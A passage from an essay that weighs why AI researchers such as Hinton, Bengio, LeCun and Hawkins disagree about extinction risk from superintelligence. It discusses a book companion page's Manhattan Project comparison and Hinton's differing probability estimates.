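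Without those three, there are two matches and three mismatches. Even this count depends on which of the four researchers each person is grouped with. Hawkins studies the brain, as Hinton did, but he also thinks that intelligence consists of a learned model of the world and that motives are separate from it. If he counts as LeCun's peer instead of Hinton's, there are three matches and two mismatches.

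Such widespread disagreement may have less to do with research programs than with the state of the field. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an If Anyone Builds It page written to accompany a book that warns of extinction, argues this by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. Nearly all of the project's scientists would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Among the three deep learning pioneers who won the Turing Award, however, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. The page calls this a sign of an immature science, whose experts build machines they don't understand. Immaturity could explain why experts disagree so much, but not why LeCun in particular dismisses the danger.

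According to the same page, Hinton's independent estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is above 50 percent. He usually gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, and has explained that he lowers it to allow for other experts who think the risk is smaller. His usual estimate therefore partly reflects their opinions, and only the higher one can show what his own research led him to believe.
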